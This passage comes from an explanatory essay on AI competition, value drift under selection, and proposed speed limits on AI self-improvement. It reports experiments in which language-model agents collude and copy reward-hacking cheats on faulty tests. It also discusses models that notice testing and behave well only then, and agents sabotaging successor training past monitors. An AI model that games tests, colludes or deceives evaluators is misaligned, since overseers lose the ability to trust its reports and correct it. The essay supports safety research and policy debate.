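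Competition could make these losses worse by leaving less time to find and correct them, but the studies did not test this. Safety declined even without rivals, so researchers cannot assume that rivalry explains a similar decline in a competitive market.

### Copying the neighbours

Agents may also change because they see others misbehave without consequences. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. When success required four colluders, training models not to collude before the experiment cut their initial rate of collusion from 76.8% to either 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the training method.

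Every agent saw what the others had done and what they had earned. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes attracted more agents, and collusion rose over the three rounds. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents. Han and colleagues describe this as a strategy spreading by imitation. The agents were also responding sensibly to their chances, because colluding works only if enough others join in. They weren't trying to beat one another, and the models did not change between rounds. The results therefore show that experience can override trained behaviour, but not that the agents' values changed.

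In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested imitation more directly, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

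Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier programs, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the programs, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test.

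In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%, but they worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

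Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these experiments provide strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, but they provide little evidence that the agents' values changed. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The agents' underlying models did not change, so the influence came mainly from what each agent had just read.

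Competition was not the cause either, since the agents were teammates. Imitation could still matter in a race, because a company's agents might copy a shortcut from a rival's published code without wanting to overtake that rival. How readily they would do so depends on the model. About four fifths of Vaid's agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that another research team, using different tasks, found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy teammates' cheats.

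## What happens to values over many rounds of competition?

A population's values can change even if no agent in it changes its own. If agents with certain values grow faster than the rest, they make up a larger share of the population after each round of competition. Biologists call this selection. It can happen without anyone intending it, unlike an owner's decision to hire an aggressive manager to gain an advantage.

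### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a fast type of agent, which values growth for its own sake, controls 10% of all resources, and a careful type controls the other 90%. If the fast type grows 5% more than the careful type in each round, it will hold half of all resources after about 45 rounds and about 94% after 100.

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. If a round is a human generation of 25 years, the fast type needs more than 1,100 years to reach half. If a round is a new AI model every two months, it needs seven and a half years.

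In 1970 the scientist George Price published an equation that separates selection from changes within agents. Let z be how strongly an agent holds some value, and let w be how many times larger its line becomes over a round. The population's average z then changes by

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄

where a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection: it is positive if agents that hold the value more strongly also grow more. E(w × Δz) measures change within lines of succession. It is the average difference between agents and their own successors, with more weight on the lines that grow most. In words, a population's values change because some agents outgrow others and because successors differ from their predecessors.

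In the example, z is 1 for the fast type and 0 for the careful type. Every successor has the same values as its predecessor, so only selection changes the types' shares. In the first round, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045 and average growth is 1.005, so the fast type's share rises by about 0.45 percentage points. The increase is largest, at about 1.2 points a round, when the two types are about equally common.

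Changes in values within a line of successors can work against selection. If 1% of the fast type's successors turn out careful in each round, the fast type's share levels off at 79%. If 5% do, the type dies out, because it loses slightly more to these changes than it gains from faster growth. Selection can favour a value for long only if successors usually inherit it.

### A society with nobody in it

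In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways selection could remove what people care about while technology kept improving. Both involve uploads, which are software copies of human brains.

In one scenario, uploads can buy mental functions from specialists. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. It later rents a language module, and finally an executive module that studies its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, so those that outsource it outcompete them. In the end, the economy would be rich, but it may consist only of modules trading with one another, and perhaps none of them would be conscious.

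This would not happen if the most efficient arrangement resembled a whole human mind, perhaps because the modules worked well only when fitted closely together. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for human neurons, which can't be copied at will or connected directly to someone else's.

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but in future, non-stop repetitive work might do so instead. People's desires already don't maximise their number of descendants. If they did, far more people would donate to sperm banks. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, people would probably evolve desires that suited present conditions better. A population of uploads could double in days, so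 it might soon consist mainly of those that wanted to copy themselves.

Play might survive as a signal of ability. But an employer that could inspect an upload directly would learn more from doing so than from watching it play, just as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on whether a borrower wears an expensive suit.

### Why Bostrom wants a single decision-maker

Bostrom favours changing which types of agent succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that people value, because it would be hard to stop harmful types from arising. Software can check each copy for errors, but an agent may also change as it learns, adds abilities or combines modules. Even preventing such changes would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

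In the worked example, taxing about 4.8% of the fast type's resources each round, and spending the revenue on something other than growth, would cancel that type's advantage. But everyone in the taxing country would then grow at the careful type's rate, and a country without the tax could grow faster. Selection would continue between countries instead of between agents. Countries that foresaw this might drop the tax before losing anything.

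Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful machine, a stable alliance or a moral code that everyone enforced. With no outside rivals, it could protect values that slowed growth.

The conclusion holds only if the default course of evolution is bad. Bostrom states this condition and says there is no strong reason to believe either that it is true or that it is false.

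### Three ways to choose the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have voted for the change if they could have.

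Any of three conditions could prevent such a future, according to Assadi:

- **A world government** could ban practices that win but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination** could do the same without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
- **A strong advantage for defence** could let groups ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there were safe from farmers however many farmers there were.

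If all three conditions fail, Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. The probability of one, provided that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI, is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not put numbers on these. If they were 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum would be 21%. Someone who thought each condition had an 80% chance of holding after the others had failed would get a minimum of only 0.8%, but they would have to be very confident about three separate questions.

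Modern life offers some evidence that competition doesn't decide everything. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although this probably makes their economies less competitive. But people may not always be rich enough to indulge such preferences, as they are today, and technology may not always change so fast that selection has little time to act on any one set of institutions.

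An evolutionary future also need not be bad. Farming made today's world possible, and most people in it are richer and healthier and live longer than almost anyone before them.

### What a careful successor costs

Checking a successor's values takes time and resources. Even if this is the only reason the careful type in the example grows more slowly, the fast type's lead still compounds over the rounds.

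As in the earlier example of hurried upgrades, an agent that cares only about its present values may still accept some drift in exchange for influence. If each unchecked successor loses 1% of those values, 37% remain after 100 rounds, but the unchecked line has 131 times as many resources as it would have had with checks. An agent that multiplies the two together will consider the result 48 times better than the result with checks. On these assumptions, checking is the better choice only if an unchecked successor would lose more than about 4.8% of its maker's values in each round.

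This calculation counts the part of the line that has drifted from the original values as worth nothing. If that part used its resources against the original values, skipping the checks would do more harm than good. The extra resources are also valuable partly because other agents have fewer, so they are worth less if every agent skips the checks.

An agent that doesn't care what its successor wants can skip the checks without giving up anything it cares about. Selection can favour this indifference only up to a point, because if successors differ too much from their makers, some won't inherit it and will start to check.

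Software may have easier ways to preserve values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines groups of uploads whose members agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of a trusted original. No copy lasts long enough for its values to drift. Each copy also starts work in peak condition, which raises output, so stable values could be an advantage in competition. But resetting doesn't make an upgrade safe, because an upgrade changes the original. Shulman expects that competition in a harsh enough market could force everyone to adopt upgrades that raised output but risked insanity or a change of values.

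Bostrom suggests that an upload could instead appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse any change that its earlier self would not have approved of. As with Gandhi's friend in the story of the pills, this works only if the upload waits long enough for the copy to judge the result.

### Can careful agents copy the winners?

Agents with different values can often behave the same way. Suppose the careful type grows more slowly only because it spends about 5% of its resources each round on music. It could instead invest everything, keep its 90% share, and listen to music after the competition ends.

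*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a premise for arguments about AI. The premise is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy and gain similar influence, even if they don't yet know what they will do with it. If this is right, values affect how agents use their influence but not how much they gain, and people who start with 90% of the resources can expect to end up with about 90% of the influence.

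In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argued that people might be unable to copy a strategy they could not understand. He also pointed out that influence over the future is useful only if people get what they really want from it. Christiano worried about a simpler failure, in which people who could have stayed in control hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

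In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could be at a disadvantage even if people could make AI do exactly what they wanted. He described "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an agent that wanted to turn everything into paper clips would not do this, because it would need the galaxy as material.

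Carlsmith gives several other examples of disadvantages that an agent can't put off until it has won. A good agent may move more slowly than its rivals because it refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, stops to think about whether its strategy is cruel, or spends resources to keep its values from drifting.

He distinguishes this problem from an ordinary race. If two civilisations waste resources rushing to colonise space, both would prefer to go slower, so they would accept a common rule. A locust would vote against the rule because it likes the race. By the common-rule test, only the first case would be a coordination failure, but people who care about what the locust destroys would have reason to object in both. The others would then also have to coordinate to keep locusts from arising or becoming powerful.

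A world of locusts might still contain some good. They would need enough intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if every mind that can model itself is conscious. Carlsmith still thinks unlimited competition could be very bad, and that the best futures probably require limits on it.

### Winning early enough to stop the game

Selection takes many rounds to have a large effect, so the winners of the first few may be able to stop it early. If someone fixed everyone's share after 20 rounds of the example, the fast type would hold about 23% instead of 94%.

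Assadi explains how AI might make this possible. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI doesn't have to age, it can use error-correcting codes to preserve its goals exactly, and its owners may be able to restore an earlier version if it drifts. A civilisation that let such systems make its most important decisions might keep the same values indefinitely. But these would be the values it had when it handed over those decisions, including any that competition had already changed.

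### Hanson's defence of drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that people's descendants would have different values with or without AI. Human culture is very flexible, and for the past 100,000 years it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects technology and the economy to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. If culture kept pace, it would change as much in 20 years as it now does in a thousand, and people might live to be outnumbered by descendants whose values they found alien.

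Hanson thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. About 50 years ago, he says, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and "basically voted no." He fears that progress would gradually stop if people could block every change they disliked. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he adds that AIs will be descendants of a kind, since people are giving them human habits such as humour, love and a respect for law. He compares the demand for perfectly obedient AI to a demand for slaves.

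*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) extends this in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it becomes powerful. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would count against any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds. One commenter answered that most arrangements of iron aren't engines, yet engineers routinely improve engines. On this view, values can change safely when people who care about them guide the change, but not when it is left to chance.

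Hanson makes a good case that human values will drift too, but that doesn't make drift good. Someone who accepts his argument could conclude that both people and AI should change more slowly. Bostrom similarly points out that the fitter competitor isn't always the better one. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but that wouldn't be a good result.

Hanson also objects to some kinds of drift. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he calls cultural drift a key problem, and *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* attributes recent drift to weak selection. In terms of the Price equation, he worries about changes within lines that selection no longer corrects. Bostrom and Carlsmith worry mainly about selection itself, so they would disagree with Hanson about whether more competition would help.

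### What each side has to assume

Bostrom and Carlsmith's concern and the case for strategy-stealing depend on different assumptions about growth, defence and copying.

| | Competition will keep changing values if | Values can survive competition if |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Some values bring faster growth for many rounds | The advantage is small, or ends before it has added up |
| Defence | A larger rival can take what a smaller one owns | A smaller agent can keep what it owns |
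| Copying | Part of the winners' advantage comes from not caring about something | Any agent can do what the winners do and pursue its own values later |

Any one of the conditions on the right could be enough to preserve a good deal. Defence is probably the most important, because it would help even agents that couldn't match their rivals' growth. In the example, if total resources can expand and nobody can steal, the careful type may still have everything it started with after 100 rounds, although its share has fallen to 6%. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the fast type would have taken all the new resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk is less concerned. They see perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be much easier than attack in space, and estimate that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone feels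 confident about how wars in space would go.

Hanson expects values to change a lot, so he has to assume instead that what succeeds will overlap with what is worth having. That has arguably been true since the invention of farming, but this is only one case, and the people who lived through the change to farming fared badly.

### The danger of a single power

A singleton could stop selection because nobody could outgrow or replace it. For the same reason, nobody could correct a bad one. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

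Past dictatorships have had to worry about succession. Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) argues that a totalitarian state can last if it solves this problem, but that it must expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as saying that such a government could also let its science and economy stagnate, which might even make it more stable.

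The tools that prevent value drift would also solve a dictator's succession problem. Shulman notes that a state could staff its police and army with copies of one loyal upload, as many as one for every other resident, and reset them before any began to doubt. A state could use this method to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

A singleton might also decay. *Earth A Status Report* calls competition at the largest scales the only robust remedy so far for "rot", the tendency of large systems to work less well as they age. Assadi points out that if a world government fell apart after a million years, competition could still shape most of the time that remained.

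Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how bad continued competition would be. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points and a good singleton would produce one worth 90. The table shows the minimum probability that a singleton would turn out well, rather than become a tyranny, for it to be as good as continued competition in expectation.

| Value of a future with continued competition | If tyranny is worth 0 | If tyranny is worth −100 |
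|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 68% |
| 70 | 78% | 89% |

Someone who expects competition to leave a lifeless economy and considers tyranny no worse than worthless should accept a fairly risky singleton, while someone who agrees with Hanson that most descendants will live worthwhile lives should accept only a very safe one. Nobody has good evidence for any of these values, and a mistake could be permanent, which is a strong reason not to create a singleton soon if there is time to wait. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising than a world government.

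The time available depends on how quickly the rounds pass. If a common rule allowed only one new AI model a year instead of one every two months, the fast type would need 45 years instead of seven and a half to gain half of all resources, assuming it gained no more from each model than before. The rule wouldn't change the direction of selection, but it would give people more time to find out whether they liked that direction.

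## What exactly should a speed limit on self-improvement limit?

Rivals who want to slow down together have to agree on something they can measure, but no single measure shows how fast an AI company is improving its models. A company can train them on more text, reward them for better answers, invent better algorithms or give its researchers better AI to work with. If a rule limits only one of these, companies will shift their effort to the others. Cyclists adapted in a similar way, taking smaller doses of banned drugs once the biological passport could detect large ones.

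The parties also have to choose between a rate limit, which sets a maximum speed of change, and a cap, which sets a maximum level. Suppose AI capability stands at 100 points and would grow by 10 a year. Under a rate limit of 5 a year, it reaches 120 after four years. Under a cap of 120, it keeps growing by 10 a year for two years and then stops. A company that starts at 90 can still grow as fast as it can until it reaches the cap.

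### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 is a rate limit. In the passage that Häggström quotes, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could still sell or study the new model during the wait. Amodei's reason is that AI has helped to build AI for years in mundane ways, such as writing code to filter data, so a law needs some line between that and models that build their successors with no human involved.

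In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic is trying, delayed it by 37. The delays are small because the company continues its research during the wait with the best model it has already put to work, which is only slightly behind the new one.

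For example, suppose a company needs 60 days to build each generation with its newest model, and works five sixths as fast with the previous one. During a 60-day wait, it does 50 days' worth of work with the previous model. It then does the last 10 days' worth at full speed, so the next generation arrives after 70 days, 10 days later than it would have without the wait.

Häggström gets 84 days for the 14-day trial by counting six generations with one wait each, which assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that. For a 60-day wait, the same method would give 360 days, almost three times Gould and Bostock's estimate.

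A fixed wait slows development by a larger percentage when progress is faster. If the company in the example needed only 30 days per generation, a 60-day wait would increase that to about 39 days, because the company would have to do part of the work with a model two generations old. That is a 31% increase, compared with 17% at the company's original pace.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates for AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak confirmation, since both estimates come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also calculated that Anthropic's six-week delay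 to pretraining, which Amodei called very substantial, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small for much the same reason, since Anthropic's other research continued.

It would be hard to judge whether a waiting period had worked by looking at when AI reached a given level of ability. In ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), a model adapted from the AI Futures Project's, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 or in February 2029, depending on how quickly AI learns to judge which research results will matter in practice. That 20-month difference is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

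Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid the wait by making ten small upgrades instead of one large one. It could also put a model to work before declaring its training finished. The agency would have to define both "significantly" and "finished".

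### Should the public get the model first?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants to add a condition. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Users would then find problems the company had missed, and governments would know what to expect.

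Without such a rule, Patel expects companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer. Releasing a model slows down research because the company has to build safeguards, interfaces and secure connections to cloud partners. The leading company also expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. As progress speeds up, even a constant delay between internal use and release would mean a larger gap in capability between internal and released models.

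Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that using such a model to build its successor is even more dangerous. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch many agents sabotaging the training of the next model.

This argument is strongest for models that might act against their developers. It is weaker for a well-behaved model whose knowledge could be misused, since a company's own staff are less likely than a malicious stranger to ask it how to make a bioweapon. A public release might also help rivals by letting them use the model for their own research during the wait. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier machine-learning research.

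### Capping how well a model predicts

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

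A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In his view, pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and other techniques mainly harness it.

A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

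Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens that come next. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about 50%, but says he doesn't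 know what they will be.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. His proposal combines a cap with a safety requirement, because the cap stays in place until people can understand and monitor the models better.

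The cap could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

### What a perplexity cap would miss

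Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to write code, solve problems and follow instructions.

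oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the higher-scoring o3.

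The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for high scores can learn to get them by cheating, which is one reason to share this worry. Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

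The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress came from later training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. A cap on pretraining set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

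Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It compares 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. If the same pattern holds for the leading companies' models, 52% of progress would continue under a cap (uncertainty range 35% to 75%), so the cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

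But Ivanov doubts that the pattern would hold under a real cap. Companies with no other way to improve would put more money and talent into later training, which could raise the 52%. They might also find that this training yields less and less without a better base model, which would lower it.

A developer cheating on a perplexity cap would, unusually, want a bad score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model. Less obvious tricks might raise the measured loss while keeping almost all of a model's useful abilities.

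Scores are hard to compare even when developers report them honestly. Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If the text in the earlier example had four tokens instead of three, with the same overall probability, the loss would be 0.58 instead of 0.77. The parties could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would find it harder to correct for differences in test material, since each company currently tests on its own code.

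Low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is confident enough. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% is never wrong, and its loss is 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten, and 40% on the tenth, gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

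### Limiting computing power

Companies need chips and electricity to train a model, so an agreement could cap these inputs instead of the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that does this. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The largest existing models took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would halt progress at the frontier rather than slow it. Lifland mentions it as one possible template for an international slowdown.

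Before a training run starts, a company can calculate how many operations it will take, but it can measure the model's abilities only after at least some of the training. However, a fixed limit on operations becomes weaker over time. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many. To keep capability from rising, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and they would have to know how fast everyone's software was improving.

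The draft treaty deals with this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence. AI Futures Project prefers to cap all the compute a company uses for AI research and development, including small experiments. Such a cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of large models.

The cap would have to be tight because research speed in Gan's model grows only with the square root of compute. To halve its speed, a company would have to cut its research compute by three quarters. If better AI made research ten times as productive, the company would have to cut its compute a hundredfold to return to its original speed.

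Under a common share, every company may use up to the same percentage of its compute for capability research, as in Gan's model. Suppose one company has a million chips and its rival has 250,000. With a 10% limit, they could use 100,000 and 25,000 chips for research, so the larger company would keep its advantage. A fixed limit of 25,000 chips each would make them equal. The larger company would therefore prefer a common share, and the smaller one a fixed amount.

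A limit on the share of compute used for research also loosens as companies' total compute grows. Suppose a company cuts its research share from 50% to 7.7%, the level at which Gan's labs gain 12 months. If its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the original amount after about 16 months. The parties would have to lower the share regularly or limit total compute as well.

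Companies would also have an incentive to relabel their research. A company might count an experiment as safety work because it tests how well a model follows instructions, though following instructions better also makes a model more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its actions. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as capability research.

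### Permission based on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this design, a company may train or use a stronger model only after a regulator accepts its case. Unlike the other limits, this one rewards faster safety research, because a company that wants to move faster has to show sooner that its models are safe.

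If the regulator requires too little evidence, a rule of this kind would let companies race as before, with more paperwork. If it requires too much, the rule would amount to a permanent ban, because researchers might have no way to meet the standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon.

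The evidence may also get worse as models improve. Pachocki expects models with a loss around 0.7 to notice more often that they are being tested, and expects current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. A model that behaves well only during tests could help its developer make a convincing case.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that a procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks giving the government this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own gains. To slow AI down now, he would rather cap research compute, because a regulator can enforce a cap without deciding how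 dangerous a model is.

### What the White House Accord covers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't limit speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted it as "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later federal legislation.

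A company can double its speed and still pass an audit of whether it follows its own safety procedures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still help produce a limit, because its signatories promised to develop shared standards. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has said a discussion of perplexity could be part of that work.

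### How much time would each limit buy?

The estimates below come from different models and assumptions, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Limit | What it measures | A way around it | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Days before a new model may help build the next | Many small upgrades | About 4 months for a 60-day wait |
| Perplexity cap | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | More reinforcement learning | Progress above the cap takes up to about twice as long |
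| Cap on training compute | Operations in a training run | Better software | Less every year, unless the cap falls |
| Common research share | Percentage of compute spent on capability research | Relabelling research | About 12 months at 7.7%, in Gan's model |
| Safety case | Evidence that the next step is safe | A persuasive case for an unsafe model | Anything from nothing to a permanent halt |

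A waiting period is the limit companies could start soonest, and Anthropic has already started one, but a waiting period alone would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. It would make sense to combine it with a cap on research compute. The cap would slow the research that continues during the wait, and the wait would keep the company from immediately using a much better model to get more out of the same compute. Stein-Perlman ranks these two designs first and second, and considers limits on the models themselves a fundamentally bad way to pace AI.

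How strict the limits should be depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

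### The costs of delay

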